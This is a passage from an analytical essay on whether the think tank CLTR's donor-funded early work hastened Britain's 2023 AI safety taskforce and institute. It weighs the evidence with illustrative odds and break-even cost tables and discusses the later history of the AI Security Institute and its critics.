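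CLTR began advising on pandemics after the pandemic had started, but it had published AI proposals eighteen months before ChatGPT's release. Comparing the two cases therefore provides little evidence about the value of having a proposal ready before a crisis.

Biosecurity also already had departments, budgets and a 2018 strategy, and any new centre would have taken powers from those departments. AI safety had almost no officials to object to a new body. This difference had nothing to do with think tanks and may explain some of the gap in speed.

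### Who has a reason to misremember

The people who know most about 2023 have an interest in how it is described. CLTR needs donors, and donors such as Founders Pledge like evidence that they chose well, so their claims of influence deserve less weight than testimony against the speaker's own interests, such as Ginns's evidence to Parliament or Belfield's modest view of the lobbying.

Officials and politicians, by contrast, rarely credit outsiders, because they want to appear to have formed their own judgement and because civil servants are supposed to be impartial. Sunak's paid work for the industry is another reason for caution about his account. Acoba's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that then advised former ministers on new jobs, concerns his post at Anthropic, whose chief executive is one of the three he remembers as decisive. Sunak also works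 for Microsoft, and has discussed the summit on *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, a podcast hosted by the company's president.

De Zoete has a similar stake, since his official biography credits him with leading the work that created the institute he now runs. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had no such stake when it credited Sunak with the summit, but it was judging the summit as an event and did not investigate where the idea came from.

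Private briefings like CLTR's leave few public records, whereas the company heads met Sunak in front of photographers. The lack of public evidence for CLTR's influence therefore counts less against it than it would for a minister or a company.

There is also a selection effect, since people study CLTR's early work because its subject became important in 2023. Many small groups spend years briefing officials on dangers that never get a prime minister's attention, and nobody later checks their reports for foresight. Some group was likely to have published on almost any subject that became urgent, so it is less impressive than it seems that CLTR's report came first.

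### A worked example with odds

It can help to put numbers on these judgements. The numbers below are invented to show the method and are not measurements.

Suppose someone starts at even odds that the groundwork caused the speed. For each piece of evidence, they estimate how likely it would be if the groundwork had caused the speed and how likely if it had not. They divide the first estimate by the second to get a likelihood ratio, then multiply their odds by that ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

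| Evidence | Chance if the groundwork caused the speed | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 AI strategy mentioned "non-aligned" AI | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Ministers' plans of March 2023 barely mentioned catastrophe | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 2 to 3 |
| Insiders quoted in the press credit others and not CLTR | 60% | 90% | 2/3 | 4 to 9 |

Odds of 4 to 9 mean a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31 per cent. The last ratio is fairly close to 1 because officials rarely credit think tanks, whether or not they listened to them. The March plans are stronger evidence because ministers wrote them after almost all the groundwork but before their change of course.

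Halving a ratio has the same effect whichever piece of evidence it belongs to, because the odds are a product:

| Change to the ratios | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Halve any one | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Halve any two | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Halve all three | 1 to 18 | 5% |
| Double any one | 8 to 9 | 47% |

Halving the ratio for the AI strategy would mean treating its wording as no evidence at all. That is defensible, since Oxford and Cambridge researchers could have supplied the word "non-aligned" without CLTR. Someone who thinks that officials store up ideas until a minister asks for them could instead double the ratio for the March plans, which would bring the answer close to even. Reasonable people could therefore reach anything from 5 to 47 per cent on this evidence, so the result is a poor basis for a precise claim.

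Even odds are also a generous starting point for the groundwork explanation. Giving the four explanations equal weight would mean starting at 3 to 1 against it, and the original ratios would then lower its probability to about 13 per cent. That calculation treats the four as mutually exclusive, although the shaping explanation can be true alongside others.

The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If CLTR kept a low profile, that might explain both the missing credit and the missing passages in the March plans, and counting each in full would exaggerate the case against CLTR.

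### What would settle the question

Some of the decisive evidence is probably in government files. The most useful documents would be the papers about the summit and the taskforce's new role that officials sent to Sunak and Chloe Smith between April and mid-June 2023. Smith was technology secretary from late April, while Donelan was on maternity leave. If any of these papers reused CLTR's proposals or recorded its advice, that would come close to proving the groundwork explanation. If they showed that the idea came from the company briefings de Zoete arranged, and nobody who wrote them had been in contact with CLTR or its work, that would rule the explanation out.

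Drafts of the joint statement of 24 May would show whether the phrase "existential threats" came from the companies or from officials. Drafts of the National AI Strategy could show who wrote the sentence on non-aligned AI. CLTR's emails with the Cabinet Office and the Office for Artificial Intelligence from 2021 to March 2023 would show when it advised them privately, and officials' calendars could confirm the meetings.

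Anyone can ask for such papers under the Freedom of Information Act, but departments can withhold material about how they formed a policy if they judge that the public interest favours secrecy. The government normally transfers its files to the National Archives after twenty years, which would be about 2043 for these papers.

Interviews could produce an answer sooner, while memories are still fairly fresh. The most useful witnesses would be de Zoete, Rajkumar, Clifford and the officials who drafted the papers for ministers, preferably including some who have left government. An interviewer should ask each of them separately when they first took the danger of advanced AI seriously and who persuaded them, and mention CLTR only afterwards, because witnesses who heard the name first might overstate its influence out of politeness. CLTR could help by publishing a dated list of its briefings before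 March 2023, including the names of officials who agreed to be identified, so that researchers could compare it with the witnesses' answers.

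## What the early grants were worth

CLTR had raised about $4.3 million by the time British AI policy began to turn in 2023. If that money bought a 10 per cent chance of bringing the Frontier AI Taskforce forward by six months, each expected month cost about $7.2 million. Nobody can measure that chance, and defensible guesses put the cost anywhere from about $1 million to more than $70 million a month. People also disagree about whether an earlier taskforce was worth having. The institute that grew out of it tests the most advanced AI models but has no power to stop a company from releasing one.

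### Giving in 2021 or waiting

In the spring of 2021, CLTR had two founders, no other staff and a report it had not yet published. Donors could not know that ChatGPT would come out within two years or that a prime minister would take an interest in AI. For all they knew, the work might achieve nothing or do harm.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, called the second worry "sign uncertainty". In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020, he could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely, because it might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure about speeding up AI, since faster economic growth could make politics less hostile but would leave less time for safety work.

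In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to $50,000. If harm were as likely as benefit, the grant would not be worth making at any price. A donor can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing but very few that do harm.

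Muehlhauser was gloomier in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, published in July 2021. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm, perhaps less than a few years earlier. Agreement had also been harder to reach than in biosecurity. When Open Philanthropy could not find grants that promised enough benefit per dollar, it preferred to spend the money on another cause or keep it for better opportunities later.

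The main argument for waiting is that a donor could learn more before choosing what to fund. Money kept back also earns a return, but at 5 per cent a year it grows by only about a tenth in two years. An early grant could pay for the wrong proposals. *Future Proof* did not recommend testing companies' models, and if ministers had adopted its £2.3 million AI package in 2021, they might have thought the subject was dealt with. Officials are also slow to change a new body once they have built it around one idea of the problem.

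Early lobbying could also set people against the donors' cause. This fear was reasonable, since the critics who accused effective altruists of capturing the government's agenda in 2023 cited the grants as evidence. Some funders were cautious about policy work throughout the period. In August 2022 a policy worker complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund, another funder of work on long-term risks, advertised for policy projects but almost never paid for them.

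A donor might answer that some goals look safe under any strategy, such as giving officials enough knowledge to decide well in a crisis. Most of CLTR's early requests on AI were of this kind. Specialists disagreed even about these, but some objectors thought the requests would make little difference, which is a smaller worry than the risk of harm.

The best argument for giving early, which Muehlhauser also made, is that trust takes years to earn. He expected an "AI crunch time", a period of perhaps two to fifteen years in which governments and companies would make the most important decisions. If it came this century, he thought it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060, and he named Britain among the countries that could be important. Because nobody yet knew the right policies, he advised people to build credibility through years of service so that they could act once the policies became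 clearer.

Open Philanthropy gave a historical example of early funding. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the task force's report, presented the findings to US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus among other senators within three or four weeks. The law they passed that year had helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. If the foundations had waited until the senators were interested, Carter would probably have had no report to show them.

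CLTR's timetable also supports the case for early funding. The EA Infrastructure Fund paid CLTR in April 2021, and CLTR published its first separate set of AI proposals seventeen months later, in September 2022. If donors had waited until ChatGPT's release and CLTR had then taken as long, the proposals would have appeared in about April 2024, almost six months after the summit. The delay might have been shorter, since an organisation can hire faster in an emergency.

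I think a careful donor in 2021 would have found a small early grant easier to defend than a large one. General support paid for staff, who could change their minds, and CLTR's did. By August 2023 they were recommending that developers assess frontier systems before release. General support therefore carried less risk of locking in a bad proposal than funding a campaign for a particular law would have.

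### The break-even calculation

The outlay is the sum of Jaan Tallinn's three grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the other gifts from before April 2023, converted at $1.30 to the pound. The fund publishes recommendations and warns that some may fall through, but the EA Forum entry on CLTR lists more than $2.8 million from the fund as received.

Expected months are the chance of success multiplied by the months gained. A 10 per cent chance of gaining six months is 0.6 expected months, so $4.3 million works out at about $7.2 million per expected month. The table varies both the chance and the number of months. The chances are illustrative because nobody can measure them.

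| Chance that the grants made the difference | 3 months gained | 6 months gained | 12 months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $72m a month | $36m | $18m |
| 5% | $29m | $14m | $7.2m |
| 10% | $14m | $7.2m | $3.6m |
| 30% | $4.8m | $2.4m | $1.2m |

The grants break even if the donor thinks having the taskforce a month sooner is worth at least the figure in the table. The public also pays for each extra month. If the taskforce had spent its first £100 million evenly over two years, it would have cost about $5.4 million a month. Adding the donors' $7.2 million gives $12.6 million, so a month of the taskforce's work would have to be worth more than twice what the government paid for it. That is quite possible for research that might prevent a serious attack or accident, but it can't be assumed.

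The outlay is also debatable. CLTR worked on biosecurity and risk management as well as AI, and a donor who attributed only a third of the money to AI would put the cost at $2.4 million a month in the central case. A donor who thought CLTR could not have succeeded without its academic and parliamentary allies should instead add the $907,000 that Tallinn gave three of them in 2021, for a cost of about $8.7 million a month. CLTR had also not spent everything it had raised by March 2023.

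The biggest difficulty is the 10 per cent figure. It is close to the 13 per cent that the invented odds gave the groundwork explanation when all four started out equally likely. But those odds are for someone looking back after the government had already turned to AI safety. The donor in 2021 also had to guess whether the government would take up AI safety in the next few years. If the donor put that at one in four, and the chance that CLTR would then matter at 13 per cent, the combined chance was about 3 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of six months is roughly 0.2 expected months, at $22 million per expected month.

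A donor might still have accepted that price, because the grants could have had benefits beyond an earlier taskforce. CLTR also advised on pandemics, and the taskforce was only one of many things ministers could have done about AI.

### Why success stories overstate the return

Suppose a donor gives $4.3 million to each of ten groups, and each has a one in ten chance of bringing a government programme forward by six months. On average, one succeeds. Anyone who studies only that group will conclude that $4.3 million bought six months, at about $0.7 million a month. But the donor spent $43 million in total, so each month actually cost about $7.2 million.

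CLTR gets attention for the same reason as the lucky group in this example. Tallinn and the other donors in the two rounds of 2021 awarded about $19.4 million to some forty organisations, and CLTR received about a tenth of it. It would be unfair to count the whole sum as spending on British AI policy, because the recipients included an institute for charter cities and several research groups that had nothing to do with government. But a donor who would have been just as pleased by a success at another policy group should include the money given to that group in the cost of CLTR's success.

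The same list includes $1,000,000 that Tallinn gave to David Krueger's research group at Cambridge in the first half of 2021, almost exactly what he gave CLTR. Krueger later helped to plan the taskforce's research. If the taskforce had become known mainly for his work, people might now be asking how a grant to a machine learning laboratory changed British policy.

Funders also tend to praise grantees after events have made them look good. Founders Pledge recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023, two months after Sunak announced the summit. Staff at Open Philanthropy (2024) included it in their suggestions for that year's giving season, a few months after making their own large grant. Looking back over Open Philanthropy's first decade in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that its early grants were old enough to show "material signs of our impact". They probably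 do show some, but a funder who looks only for signs of impact will overlook the grants that achieved nothing.

The Soviet weapons story has the same problem and is a better case to learn from. Muehlhauser chose it because it had gone well, and warned that it only illustrated how large the effect of technology policy can be. His footnotes quote Carter's account of the meeting with the senators, according to which Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Carter stayed afterwards to help them draft the bill. Carter's report may therefore have improved the law or hastened it without being the reason it exists, much like the more modest claims about CLTR's influence.

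Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt argued in 2011 that politics is too unpredictable for a funder to judge advocates by whether a particular campaign succeeded. A funder should look instead at how well an organisation adapts over many years, and at the results of all its grants together. Open Philanthropy took a similar view of its own portfolio. Under the approach it called "hits-based giving", most grants could fail if a few succeeded on a very large scale.

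A donor following this advice would ask what CLTR could do in 2022, before anyone knew how things would turn out. It had hired an AI specialist, submitted evidence to parliamentary inquiries and sent ministers proposals that they mostly did not adopt. That is a respectable record for a group with eight or fewer employees, though much less exciting than the story of the taskforce.

### What the taskforce became

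After winning the July 2024 election, Labour kept the AI Safety Institute that the previous government had created, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser, now runs it. Its public funding has reportedly reached £360 million, apparently over several years, compared with £100 million for the original taskforce.

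AISI's access to unreleased models has also lasted. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models this year. Its testers looked for vulnerabilities before companies and public services built the models into critical infrastructure. When the government first asked for access in 2023, officials were not sure what to ask for.

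AISI also organised the International AI Safety Report, in which more than a hundred experts summarised the research on advanced AI, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments. The report is the most direct continuation of the 2023 summit's aim of building a shared understanding of the risks.

AISI's legal powers have hardly changed. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the autumn of 2026. Companies still give AISI their models voluntarily. In the summer of 2025, a lobbyist for one of the largest technology companies told Dunn that meaningful regulation was a distant prospect, and guessed that only about thirty members of Parliament had any real understanding of AI. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the institute had learned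 a great deal about frontier models but still had no authority over them.

### Whether the turn did good

Cavanaugh and Singer argue that British leadership helped. They compare AISI's work to crash-testing a car, and say Britain has shaped the science of advanced AI and the international discussion of it, although the leading developers are American and Chinese. They also think early access helps national security and economic growth, and mention that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around AISI.

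The access and the international report are real achievements, and both depended on the government starting early enough to recruit people the companies trusted. The jobs are weaker evidence, because firms that check AI systems also work on bias, privacy and ordinary reliability, and many would have customers without AISI. Cavanaugh and Singer do not name a model that a company changed or withheld because of British tests, which would be the clearest evidence of a safety improvement, though companies may have fixed problems privately. Cavanaugh was also a summer fellow at GovAI, which worked closely with CLTR, so he is not fully independent.

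A stronger point in Britain's favour is that its programme lasted. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, while three successive British prime ministers kept AISI. For anyone who valued state testing of models in 2023, it was useful to have a second government that could do it in case the United States stopped.

The critics mainly object that the programme made AI companies look responsible without requiring much of them. In their paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that companies have no financial reason to resist an emphasis on distant risks: if AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. Companies can take part in safety research while avoiding responsibility for harms they are causing now. The critics also object to the assumption that very powerful AI is inevitable, because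 officials who accept it ask how to make the technology safe and stop asking whether, or under what conditions, companies should build it. They cite the Alignment Project, an AISI-backed research programme, as an example of where the money goes.

This objection fits voluntary testing quite well. A company that lends its model to AISI can publicise this whatever the testers found, and it keeps control of the release. The objection fits CLTR less well, since it had proposed licences, liability and pre-release assessments, all of which would have cost developers money. Loi and colleagues' argument also applies too broadly. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model would be very bad for its developer's profits long before anyone lost control of the technology, and AISI spends much of its effort on that danger.

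Other critics think that the summit and the institute displaced regulation. Ministers could point to AISI when asked what they were doing about AI, and Donelan had said in 2023 that they could not regulate well until they understood the technology better. That argument was reasonable for a year or two, but it is harder to accept now that AISI has spent almost three years studying the leading models.

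But displacement requires that a law would otherwise have passed, and there is little sign of one. Ministers had chosen to avoid new legislation by July 2022, well before the turn. Dunn gives other reasons for the delay, saying that no government body had clear authority over AI and that industry lobbied a Parliament that mostly did not understand the technology. In November 2024, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a way to make public services more productive. Simon Case, who attended, recalled "real enthusiasm" from ministers who were just learning how hard their jobs were. By then Matt Clifford, who had helped to design the safety taskforce, was also advising Starmer.

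So the people who had drawn one prime minister's attention to the dangers of AI helped to interest the next in its benefits. This supports a narrower criticism than displacement, which is that the turn to safety gave technology founders and company heads a regular place in the government's discussions of AI, and they kept it when the subject changed to growth. Some had that access before 2023, but a summit built around the companies' cooperation made this look normal.

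A donor can include this disagreement in the break-even calculation. The central case assumes a 10 per cent chance that the work brought the taskforce forward by six months. If there was also a 5 per cent chance that it did equal harm, by entrenching the companies or delaying a law, the expected gain falls from 0.6 months to 0.3, and each expected month gained costs $14 million. A donor who thinks harm was as likely as benefit would expect no gain, and would have been right to keep the money.
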